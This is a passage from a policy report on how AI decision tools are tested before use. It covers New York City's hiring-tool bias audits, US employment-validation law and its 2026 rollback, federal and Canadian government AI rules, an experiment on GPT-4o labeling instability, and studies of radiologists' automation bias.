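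A better way to judge a bank's validation is by what it has changed. In 2011, the Federal Reserve treated both the validators' critical review and the actions taken on their findings as signs of quality. If validators examined 200 models in a year and did not reject, restrict or send back any, the developers may have been exceptionally good, but more probably the validators lacked influence. The American changes of 2026 should reduce paperwork, especially at smaller banks. They may also reduce validators' influence, because a validator who wants to delay a profitable model can no longer warn that examiners will criticise the bank simply for departing from the guidance.

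## Employers using hiring tools: New York City's bias audit law

Employers in New York City must have an independent auditor test a hiring tool before they use it. The auditor has to check only whether the tool favours some groups of applicants over others, not whether the applicants it favours turn out to be good at the job. A bank's validators, by contrast, test whether a credit model predicts defaults.

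New York City's bias audit requirement comes from Local Law 144, enacted in 2021, which covers promotion as well as hiring. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an employer may use an "automated employment decision tool" only if the tool has had a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates have received certain notices. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

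### How auditors calculate the impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool recommends 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.6 (24% divided by 40%).

| | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 40% | 1.00 |
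| Women | 100 | 24 | 24% | 0.60 |

The women's ratio is 24 divided by 40, or 0.60. Under the *four-fifths rule* used in American employment practice, a ratio below 0.80 generally counts as evidence of *adverse impact*, meaning that a procedure disadvantages a group, whether or not anyone intended it to. The tool in the example would have had to select at least 32 women to meet the rule.

Auditors calculate the ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations such as Hispanic women, but they do not have to calculate it by age or disability. The city sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.60 has complied with Local Law 144 and may keep using the tool. However, the published figure could help a rejected applicant who sues for discrimination under another law.

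When a tool scores applicants without selecting anyone, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss differences near the top, where employers choose whom to interview. If 500 men and 500 women apply and half of each group score above the median, the ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if 80 of the 100 highest scorers are men and the employer interviews only those 100, women's selection rate is a quarter of men's.

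Employers may rely on an audit arranged by the tool's vendor if the auditor is independent of both the vendor and the employer. An employer that has never used the tool, and so has no results of its own, may also rely on results from other employers' applicants, but pooled figures can hide a problem at one company. A tool with a ratio of 0.95 across forty employers could have a ratio of 0.60 at one of them, perhaps because that company hires for a different kind of job. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers to common questions, makes employers responsible for ensuring that an audit was done.

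### A perfect ratio from a useless tool

The bias audit does not measure validity, which here means whether the score predicts how well someone will do the job. A program that selected applicants at random would be useless for hiring but would do very well in the audit, because its impact ratios would be close to 1.00.

The ratio also does not show whether the tool makes more mistakes with one group. Suppose that half of the applicants of each sex would do the job well, and the tool selects 40 men and 40 women:

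| | Would do the job well | Of these, selected | Would not do it well | Of these, selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 50 | 36 | 50 | 4 | 1.00 |
| Women | 50 | 22 | 50 | 18 | 1.00 |

The tool rejects 28% of the suitable men and 56% of the suitable women. A recruiter who interviewed only the people it selected would never meet the 28 suitable women it had rejected, and might conclude that the company attracts few suitable female applicants.

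A low ratio is also ambiguous. The tool may penalise women for something irrelevant to the job, or fewer of the women who applied may have had a qualification the job needs. With few applicants, the ratio may be low by chance, as when a tool selects four of ten men and two of ten women.

### The older duty to show that a test predicts performance

American employment law has a longer history of examining whether tests work. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court considered a company that required a high school education or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Both requirements had a disparate impact on Black applicants and employees, and neither was significantly related to job performance. The Court held that the requirements violated Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, even though lower courts had found no intent to discriminate.

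In 1978, four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), turned this principle into detailed guidance, the *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. Under the Guidelines, any selection procedure with an adverse impact by race, sex or ethnicity is discriminatory "unless the procedure has been validated in accordance with these guidelines". The Guidelines therefore apply to a machine-learning score as well as to a written exam.

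An employer that follows the Guidelines therefore starts with the same calculation as a New York auditor. If women's ratio is 0.60, the employer must then show that the procedure is valid, change it to eliminate the adverse impact, or find another legal justification. Of these steps, Local Law 144 requires only the calculation. But the Guidelines generally require validation only where there is adverse impact, so they would not stop an employer from using the random program either.

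An employer can validate a hiring tool by running it on current employees and comparing their scores with their performance at work. This requires a sensible measure of performance and enough employees. If supervisors underrate women, a tool that also underrates women will look accurate when compared with the supervisors' ratings. The Guidelines generally call for a relationship between scores and performance strong enough that chance would produce it less than 5% of the time. With 100 employees, the correlation must be at least about 0.20, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. With 30 employees, it must be at least about 0.36, which many useful tests would not reach.

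Smaller employers can avoid this by running validity studies together or using studies that someone else carried out. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (2016) covers each option in a separate section. A test publisher's study can count, but the employer has to show that its own job is similar to the ones in the study.

The *No assumption of validity* section of the Code of Federal Regulations bars employers from treating a test as valid because of its general reputation, its name, how often others use it, "all forms of promotional literature", or the testimonials and credentials of sellers, users or consultants. This is stricter than most of the rules for other professions. A hospital manager who bought a sepsis model because hundreds of other hospitals had it would have been relying on the kind of evidence this section excludes.

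The vendor may not have much better evidence either. Many new recruitment products are built on another company's general-purpose language model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, worked with a bank's software and compliance teams on how such a product could comply with the EU's AI Act. They found that the company building the product may be unable to get the technical information it needs from the model's developer, which makes it harder for the employer to oversee the system. An employer can still test such a product on its own staff, because the test requires only the scores.

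### The attack on the Guidelines in 2026

The federal government now opposes the Guidelines. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion that the Justice Department gave the EEOC on 9 June, concludes that they are unlawful and unconstitutional. Its main argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will base decisions on race to avoid it.

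The opinion's best example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters a promotion exam, and white candidates did better than others. The city threw out the results because it feared a lawsuit over the disparity. The Supreme Court held that throwing them out was itself racial discrimination, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence for believing it would lose such a lawsuit.

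An employer whose audit under Local Law 144 shows an impact ratio of 0.60 for women may face legal claims whether or not it changes the tool. If it adjusts the tool to select more women, the men it then rejects may bring a claim. If it does nothing, the women may. Evidence that the tool's scores predict job performance would give the employer a defence for keeping it, and evidence that they don't would give it a reason to drop the tool that is unrelated to race or sex. The law requires employers to publish the ratio but not to gather this evidence.

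The Office of Legal Counsel would instead ask employers for less evidence. In its view, selection procedures such as aptitude tests and background checks are presumptively job-related, and an employer has to show only that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose. According to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026), the office also calls the validation process in the Guidelines "incomprehensible" and far beyond anything in Title VII. The Guidelines are technical, but the presumption is much easier to accept for a typing test given to typists than for a score whose inputs the employer doesn't know.

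The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that the opinion lacks the force of law and that they can still be liable. Since 1991, Title VII has expressly required an employer whose practice causes a disparate impact to show that the practice is "job related for the position in question and consistent with business necessity". Even if the employer shows this, it can lose if it refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact.

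Federal agencies have nevertheless begun to act on the opinion. In July, OPM, the federal government's personnel office, removed references to the Guidelines from its regulations. It kept its own requirements that hiring practices be job-related, professionally developed and based on sound job analysis, so agencies must still consider validity before adopting a test. The law firm Ogletree noted that rescinding the Guidelines was one of ten actions on the EEOC's agenda, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

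On 8 December 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to rescind the Guidelines' selection standards, including the four-fifths rule, according to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*. TrustList is a minor outlet, and NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) covers other votes the commission took that week but not this one. Either way, employers can still be liable for disparate impact under Title VII. The Labor Department's own copy of the Guidelines, *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)*, was still in the Code of Federal Regulations in June.

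The EEOC is now much less likely to ask employers for a validity study. It will also find it harder to identify employers to investigate, because it voted to stop collecting large companies' annual figures on the race and sex of their workers. Its chair, Andrea Lucas, says it can still subpoena such data. But rejected applicants can still sue, and a validity study is still the most obvious way for an employer to show that its tool is related to the job.

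### How a human decision-maker takes a tool outside the law

Local Law 144 applies only if a tool's output serves to "substantially assist or replace" discretionary decision-making. The city's final rule narrows this phrase to three situations:

- the employer relies solely on the tool's score, classification or recommendation
- the employer uses the output as one criterion among several and gives it more weight than any other
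- the employer uses the output to overrule a conclusion drawn from other factors, including a human's decision

An employer that gives 40% of the weight to a tool's score, 30% to experience and 30% to an interview needs a bias audit. If it changes the weights to 30%, 35% and 35%, it no longer needs one, even though the software is the same and every applicant still gets a score.

Official weights can also be misleading. If interviewers give nearly everyone seven or eight out of ten and most applicants have similar experience, differences in the tool's score will determine most of the ranking even if its official weight is 30%. An employer would have to analyse its past decisions to discover this, which the city does not require.

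A tool is even harder to classify when an employer tells recruiters to treat its score as "one factor" and consider the whole application. Whether the law covers the tool then depends on what recruiters do in practice. If 1,000 people apply and a recruiter takes three minutes over each file, reading them all takes 50 hours. A recruiter with half a day will probably read only the highest scorers' files and reject everyone else on the score alone, which would bring the tool under the law. But the employer describes its own process, and it has an incentive to choose a description that avoids an audit.

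In New York, human involvement can remove the duty to test the tool. Under the EU's AI Act, a recruitment tool is high-risk even if HR staff make the final decision. The European approach seems better because outsiders can establish a product's purpose fairly easily, while only the recruiter, if anyone, knows how much weight they gave a score. New York's approach does spare employers from auditing tools that barely affect a decision, but the city should at least require them to record why they think a tool is exempt.

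### The search for published audits

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers, as a job applicant might, for the audit results and notices that the law requires. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

An employer without a published audit might have broken the law, but it also might not use an automated tool, or might have decided that its tool doesn't substantially assist its recruiters. Nobody outside the company can tell which is true, so the study doesn't conclude that the roughly 95% of employers without a published audit broke the law. It uses the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which the absence of an audit is not evidence that the employer needed one.

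The study cannot give a compliance rate because it is unknown how many of the 391 employers used a covered tool. The 18 that published an audit could be all of the employers that used such a tool, or only 6% of them if 300 did. The study does show that a job applicant in New York will rarely find an audit to read.

An employer also has little to gain from publishing a bad result. The penalty for a violation is between $500 and $1,500, though each day can count as a separate violation. A published ratio of 0.60 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case. An employer that dislikes its audit result might well reconsider whether its recruiters rely on the tool enough for the law to apply.

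In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city department's enforcement of the law. The audit covered July 2023 to June 2025, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the state's auditors looked at 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance. The city's department had found one. The 17 are only potential breaches, and the auditors, like Wright's students, had difficulty knowing which tools the law covers. Still, two reviews of the same law should not differ by a factor of 17. The audit called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

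The department had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about automated hiring tools in those two years. Most of the state auditors' test calls to the city's helpline also went to the wrong place. According to a summary of the audit on the local news blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying breaches where employers had neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Better call handling would not solve this problem, since applicants can hardly complain about a tool they don't know the employer used.

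The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations, so employers can expect closer checks. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how algorithmic and automated employment tools affect employees. Neither step changes the definition of a covered tool or adds a validity test.

### Illinois, Colorado and California

Other states have not copied New York City's audit requirement. Illinois amended its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026, to prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions and to require employers to notify people that they use it (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). The Illinois law does not require an audit before a tool is used, but employers have a reason to test their tools because they are liable if the tools discriminate.

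Colorado came closer than any other state to imposing a general duty to assess AI tools before using them. Its 2024 AI law would have required employers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Most would also have had to complete an impact assessment for each high-risk system that included the metrics they used to evaluate its performance and its known limitations. Lawmakers postponed the law from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May before it took effect.

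The replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, applies from 1 January 2027 and is much narrower, dropping the impact assessments and the general duty of care. Employers will have to tell applicants when they use an automated tool that materially influences a decision, explain an unfavourable outcome, and give the applicant a chance to correct wrong data and ask for a human review. Colorado will in effect check individual results instead of the tool. A review can help an applicant whose degree the software misread, but it will do little for a group the tool consistently underrates.

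Rules from California's Civil Rights Council, in force since 1 October 2025, apply the state's existing ban on employment discrimination to automated systems, including those that only facilitate a human decision. Unlike New York City's law, the rules do not require employers to test their tools, but they make *anti-bias testing* relevant evidence when an applicant sues. A court may consider how good, recent and broad the testing was, what it found and how the employer responded, or the fact that no testing was done. Employers must keep the data from these systems for four years.

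This gives employers a better incentive than New York's law does. A New York employer gets the same credit for a superficial audit as for a thorough one, and none for acting on the result. In California, thorough testing should help an employer's defence if it fixed the problems it found, but testing could hurt that defence if the employer ignored them. The disadvantage is that an employer will not learn whether its testing was good enough until a court considers it. Some employers may avoid testing so that they cannot be accused of ignoring a known problem, but the rules discourage this by letting the absence of testing count against them too.

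### Mobley v. Workday

The most closely watched American lawsuit over hiring software is *Mobley v. Workday*, in a federal court in California. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and was rejected every time. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. He argues that the software screens people out by race, age and disability.

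Workday replied that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. In July 2024, Judge Rita Lin allowed the main claims to proceed on the theory that Workday acts as the employers' agent. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that the software recommended some candidates and rejected others, and so did more than apply the employers' criteria. She saw no reason to treat decisions made by software differently from decisions made by people, since doing so could undermine the discrimination laws.

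In May 2025, she let the age claim go forward on behalf of applicants aged 40 and over who had applied through Workday since September 2020 and been denied recommendations. Workday had told the court that employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in that period, so the group could be very large. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. Even if Workday is liable as an agent, employers remain responsible for their own hiring.

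Age is also where Local Law 144 would help an employer least. A New York company could commission an audit every year, publish excellent ratios by sex and race, and still not know whether its tool rejects older applicants more often. To find out, it would have to compare selection rates by age. If the rates differed, it would then have to test whether the scores predict performance among its older and younger employees.

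## Government departments: rules on testing before use and what they leave open

American federal agencies must test an AI tool before using it only if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with serious effects. They can therefore avoid testing by giving the output less weight, just as employers in New York City can avoid a bias audit. Canadian departments must test their tools for bias even when an official makes the final decision. Neither government sets a minimum accuracy or tells departments which errors to count, so a department can follow either rule and still learn little about its tool.

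### The American memorandum

The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sent agencies the federal rule, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, in April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the Biden administration. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* notes that M-25-21 kept the earlier requirements for testing, impact assessments and monitoring. The rule binds agencies but gives the public no rights to enforce, and it does not cover national security systems.

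The strictest requirements apply to *high-impact* AI. A use is high-impact if the output is a principal basis for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on, for example, someone's civil rights, safety, or access to jobs or public services. OMB presumes that 15 kinds of use are high-impact, including diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, detecting benefit fraud and hiring federal staff. An agency can rebut the presumption if an official explains in writing to its chief AI officer why the use does not meet the definition.

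Before deploying a high-impact tool, the agency must run tests that reflect the real-world results it expects. If it has no access to the code, model or data, it must test another way, such as querying the tool and observing the answers, or giving the vendor test data and getting the results back. A vendor's secrecy therefore doesn't excuse an agency from testing, just as it didn't excuse South Wales Police. Querying the tool directly is better, because an agency that hands over its test cases depends on the vendor to report the results honestly. It also can't safely reuse those cases, because the vendor could train the next version on them.

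The agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the tool's expected benefit compared with the existing process, the data behind the tool and whether they suit its purpose, and the possible effects on privacy and civil rights. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the tool reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk. The reviewer can point out gaps, but the rules do not require the reviewer to have enough influence to stop the tool, as a bank's validators must.

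Agencies must also train the tool's operators, arrange suitable human oversight and give people a timely human review of decisions that harm them, where appropriate. OMB states that a use can be high-impact "whether there is or is not human oversight".

The requirements have two main exceptions. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer certifies them, although agencies should still apply the requirements where practicable. The judges in Bridges thought that information mattered more before or during a trial. The chief AI officer can also waive a requirement for a particular tool if meeting it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must recertify each waiver every year, and the agency must publish a summary of the reasons for it.

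OMB also leaves some practical questions open. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors struggled to tell when in the purchasing process to do the assessments. An agency that waits until it has signed the contract has less freedom to act on a bad result.

### What agencies reported in 2026

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document that they met the requirements for each high-impact use, or stop using the tool. The news site FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done, and its article *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* describes very mixed results. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the risk management entries for 90 high-impact tools, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies, and took four others out of use. NASA had not finished the independent review of its one high-impact use. The departments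 of Justice, Health and Homeland Security were among those that had published no update. Homeland Security's tools include an app that identifies people from photographs its agents take.

Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) analysed the 2025 inventories, in which 41 agencies reported more than 3,600 uses of AI and classed 445 of them (12.3%) as high-impact. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of the required risk-management information. Agencies had been publishing these inventories since January, so some may have filled the gaps by April. Others may have tested their tools without reporting it, and even a completed entry is weak evidence that the testing was good.

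FedScoop found few waivers in use. The Energy Department had one for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, though it did not class the tool as high-impact. Agencies rarely need a waiver if they can decide that a tool is not high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, they decided this for 110 uses that OMB presumes to be high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across two years of inventories and found 32 that had lost their high-risk label. In over half of these cases, the agency's reason was that the output was not the principal basis for a decision.

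One of the 32 was a tool that helps FBI field offices sort threats. If such a tool ranks a serious threat too low, agents may not read about it in time to use their judgement. An agency might still think the tool's output is not a principal basis for any decision, because an agent presumably decides what to do about each threat.

Agencies have taken more latitude than the memorandum's text gives them. OMB wrote "a principal basis", which allows a decision to have several, and warned that AI can create risks even when it only informs a decision. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it would be easier to ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process. Her test is clearer, but it would also cover a search tool that finds an applicant's file.

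Some agencies, including the Small Business Administration (SBA), reported no high-impact uses. The SBA's inspector general has since concluded that the agency needs to classify such uses better, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026).

### When an official's review removes the duty to test

OPM, the federal personnel office, has encouraged agencies to read the category narrowly. It complained in *Hey Siri, hire a federal employee* that agencies were being "overly cautious" about AI while the average hire took 87 days. On 27 August 2026 it gave them, in consultation with OMB, its interpretation of the rule.

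OPM's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026) states that an AI output is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result. The agency then does not have to do the pre-deployment testing or impact assessment that OMB requires for high-impact uses. This can apply to tools that screen CVs, suggest which applicants to reject or score candidates.

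OPM says that human oversight alone does not exempt a tool from being treated as high-impact. The decision must rest on the official's own judgement of the application. If officials simply ratify the AI's output, or their written reasons only restate the AI's, the agency must treat the use as high-impact. The same applies if nobody can trace a score back to the hiring criteria. Whether or not the use is high-impact, agencies must show that their selection criteria relate to the job, and when AI screens applicants for eligibility, they must sample its results to measure its accuracy.

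These conditions are stricter than New York City's, but they are hard to verify because the agency has to describe the officials' review before it knows how they will behave once they have the tool. Meeting the conditions also takes up much of the time the tool is meant to save. If 1,000 people apply for a job and an official needs ten minutes to read each application in full, the independent review takes about 167 hours. Officials who do all of that reading gain little from the AI's summaries, and if they skip some of it, they are relying on a tool that the agency should have tested.

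In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal* (2026), Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objects that the requirements may not cover a tool that assesses candidates and makes recommendations, even though it will obviously influence who gets the job. OPM's best reply is that extra procedure delays hiring, but a test on a few hundred past applications would not take long. OPM itself also reminds agencies that they may still adopt high-impact tools.

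A waiver can also let an agency replace testing with human review. In OPM's model waiver, an agency asks to skip a requirement and lists the "compensating controls" that remain. The first example of these controls is human review and certification.

Relying on human review as a safeguard requires staff whom agencies may not keep. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*, reports that Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, told a conference in October that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" after staffing cuts. He would instead give AI agents minimal privileges and monitor them continuously. An official from Customs and Border Protection disagreed and wanted to keep people involved. If an agency skips the test because an official reads every file, and later cuts that official's job, it has neither the test nor the review.

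### Canada's directive

Canada's federal rule, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, dates from 2019. It gives departments duties whenever they use a system to make an administrative decision, or a related assessment, about a client. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* confirms that the directive applies even where "an officer makes the final decision", which is close to where Friedler would draw the line.

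The department first completes a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, and publishes the results. The score places the system on one of four levels, from little impact to very high impact. In the directive's 2023 version, the main requirements that depend on the level were these:

| Level | Outside experts who must review the system | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
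|---|---|---|---|
| I | none | may be automated | no special approval |
| II | at least one | may be automated | no special approval |
| III | at least one | a person | the department's deputy head |
| IV | at least two | a person | the Treasury Board |

The requirements for expert review and human involvement increase together, and a department can't substitute one for the other. It must publish the experts' review, or a summary, before it launches the system. The experts may come from elsewhere in government, a university or a private company.

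At every level, a department must have processes in place before launch for testing both the data and the model for unintended biases and other factors that could make outcomes unfair. The 2023 amendments added testing of the model, after the Government of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* pointed out that the directive dealt only with bias in data. A model trained on representative data can still be much less accurate for a minority group. Suppose 5% of a benefit's applicants write in French, and so do 5% of the people in the training data. A model that is right about 98% of the English applications and 70% of the French ones would still have an overall accuracy of 96.6%.

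When a Canadian government department uses proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it for an audit, investigation or court case, and the right to let outsiders examine it.

The questionnaire can, however, understate risks that a department has not investigated. The 2024 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* told departments to select the lowest-scoring option when they did not know an answer. Where a higher score means more risk, a department that has not looked into a danger is treated like one that has ruled it out, and may need fewer reviewers as a result. In Bridges, by contrast, the Court of Appeal held that failing to find out was itself a breach.

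The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025. According to the Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government*, the changes improved testing and monitoring, made senior officials more accountable and added more detailed questions about systems to the questionnaire. By late November 2025 the government had published a basic register of its AI systems. It compiled the register partly from parliamentary answers and access to information requests, which suggests it did not have a complete list before.

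### What one test of one setup can miss

A tool that sorts letters or parliamentary questions by topic would probably fall outside both countries' strictest duties, because it makes no decisions about individuals. It can still affect which problems ministers notice. Yorke tested such a tool by having eight setups of GPT-4o sort 1,200 parliamentary questions by topic. The setups differed in ways a department might choose without much thought, such as whether the prompt contained examples or asked the model to reason before answering.

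A department that tested only Yorke's default setup, and only once, would have found that 69.6% of the labels matched those of human coders. The other setups scored within two points of this, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The department might reasonably conclude that the wording of the prompt hardly matters.

That is true of the overall score, but about a quarter of the questions received different labels depending on the setup. For 17.9% of them, at least one setup matched the human coders and at least one did not. If the department later rewrote the prompt, the tool's accuracy might stay the same while many letters went to a different team.

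Even the same setup did not always give the same answers. Yorke ran the default setup five times with the setting that should minimise randomness, and 5.4% of the questions changed label at least once. Any two runs differed on an average of 2.8% of the labels. A department that sorted 10,000 letters twice could expect about 280 of them to get a different label the second time, which it could not discover from a single run.

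A department might run several setups and trust the labels on which they all agree. In Yorke's experiment, the setups all agreed on 908 questions, but on 191 of these (21%) their label differed from the human one. The setups use the same model, so they can make the same mistakes. People who checked only the questions on which the setups disagreed would never see these 191.

Leaving out the disputed questions also makes a tool look better than it is. The default's accuracy rises from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels change. A supplier could truthfully report the higher figure, so a buyer should ask which cases were left out. In this experiment, the exclusions removed half of the questions about public lands.

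The largest effect was on human review. Yorke's simulated rule sent an output to a person if the model's confidence score was below 0.99. Applied to 10,000 outputs, the figures for two of the setups would give:

| Setup | Sent to a reviewer | Not sent, and different from the human label |
|---|---|---|
| Default | 3,600 | about 1,050 |
| Step-by-step reasoning before the answer | 90 | about 3,100 |

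If a department tested the default and then switched to step-by-step reasoning, its reviewers would have almost nothing to review. The department could easily take this for an improvement, although even perfect reviewers would now leave three times as many errors in place. Part of the difference may be an artefact of how Yorke extracted the scores.

These differences matter more for some uses than for others. The same five topics were the most common under every setup, so a minister who wanted a rough idea of what Parliament asks about could have used any of the setups. But government operations and international affairs swapped first and second place under three of them. The differences were larger for small topics. For the 60 questions about public lands, 440 of the 480 labels differed from the human coding, and most of those 440 put the question under one of the two largest topics. A team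 responsible for public lands relying on these labels would have thought that MPs had almost lost interest in the subject.

Yorke's exact figures should not be applied to other tools. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one might match the human coders more often or change its answers less. The experiment covers one task, with questions from 1997 to 2008. Human coders gave each question a single topic, although some questions fit several, so a label counted as an error may be defensible. Yorke also had to leave out nine of the original 17 setups after losing their results, and ran the repeats five months later, when the model may have changed. Whatever the exact figures, a department can learn how stable its own tool is only by running it more than once and in more than one setup.

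### What British and EU documents ask for

Yorke then examined 37 official documents, 19 from the UK and 18 from the EU, to see whether they would lead an organisation to find such problems. Both sets of documents call for organisations to test AI before use, monitor it, test it again after changes and have people review outputs when the stakes are high.

The British documents leave most of the testing to the public body that uses the tool. The government's AI Playbook asks that body to identify objective measures for assessing outputs, but sets neither a measure nor a pass mark. The AI Testing and Assurance Framework for the public sector recommends checking whether similar prompts produce inconsistent answers. It also recommends testing the human safeguards, including the triggers that refer a case to a person and the ability of non-technical staff to spot invented or biased output. A guide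 by several countries' public audit offices suggests running the same prompt several times. All of this is guidance, and Yorke found that the British documents seldom specify what should happen if a tool fails a check.

In the EU, the AI Act makes providers responsible for much of the testing and lets them choose the metrics and thresholds for high-risk systems. It requires consistent performance but does not define how to measure it. The contrast is partly due to Yorke comparing legislation with a good deal of non-binding guidance. Yorke was also the only person who coded the documents, with help from AI, and studied what they require rather than what organisations do.

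The British framework gives one illustrative figure, that reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. A department could meet this threshold and still know little about how reliable the tool is. If reviewers accept 41 of 50 outputs, or 82%, the true share could be anywhere from about 69% to 90%. The result also depends on how the department asks reviewers to judge the outputs. A reviewer who sees that the AI has labelled a question about a women's refuge "social welfare" may well accept the label, but one who labels the question without seeing the AI's answer might choose "law and crime".

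### For and against leaving the measures open

There is a good case for letting departments choose their own measures. Yorke draws on the theory of *management-based regulation*, in which a regulator requires organisations to develop their own controls but leaves the details to them because they know the task better. A fixed pass mark of 80%, for example, would be needlessly strict for a tool that suggests themes for a researcher to explore and far too lenient for one that decides whose benefits to stop. Similarly, a rule that required Yorke's checks would suit a tool that sorts text into topics better than one that drafts letters.

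The argument against this starts from the experiment. A department that can choose its setup, exclusions and review rule can raise its reported accuracy by nine points, or cut its reviewers' workload by 97%, without improving the tool. It can do this without being dishonest, because each choice can look sensible on its own.

Using this discretion also requires expertise, which many departments lack. Brookings found that fewer than 3% of the federal government's technical job advertisements since 2016 mentioned AI. Contractors were involved in developing 72% of the tools already in operation for which agencies reported how the tool was developed. In such cases, the people who best understand the choices may work for the company that wants to sell the tool.

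Yorke would leave departments their discretion but make them justify how they use it. They would keep a short record of the tool's purpose, the version and setup they tested, the cases they left out, the labels that changed between runs or setups, the rule for human review and anything they had not tested. This seems a sensible compromise, and much of it would take little work. A department can find out how often the tool's answers change by running it repeatedly on the same material, without any human labels. Nobody has yet tested whether such records improve decisions. They would probably work best where someone outside the project has to read them, as Canada requires for systems above the lowest level. But the Canadian government's own review found that this peer review needed to become more transparent and effective.

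## Experiments on whether reviewers catch AI errors

American agencies and New York employers can sometimes skip testing an AI tool because a person makes the final decision. This makes sense only if that person rejects the tool's wrong answers and keeps its right ones. Researchers can measure both in experiments because they know which answers are wrong. In these experiments, professionals usually do better with AI than without it, but they also accept many of its mistakes, including some they would have avoided on their own.

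### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale that guides what happens to a patient next. The researchers chose a suggested rating for each mammogram, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, the researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility. Of the remaining 40, 12 were wrong.

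| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the ratings right when the suggestion was wrong. Nobody rated the mammograms without a suggestion, so the study does not show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The study began with ten correct suggestions, and a hospital that judged a new tool by its first ten results could end up with the same misplaced confidence.

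*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found that experience gave more protection. Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in only 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 for the same scans without AI. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. With so few readers, this is weak evidence that experts are immune.

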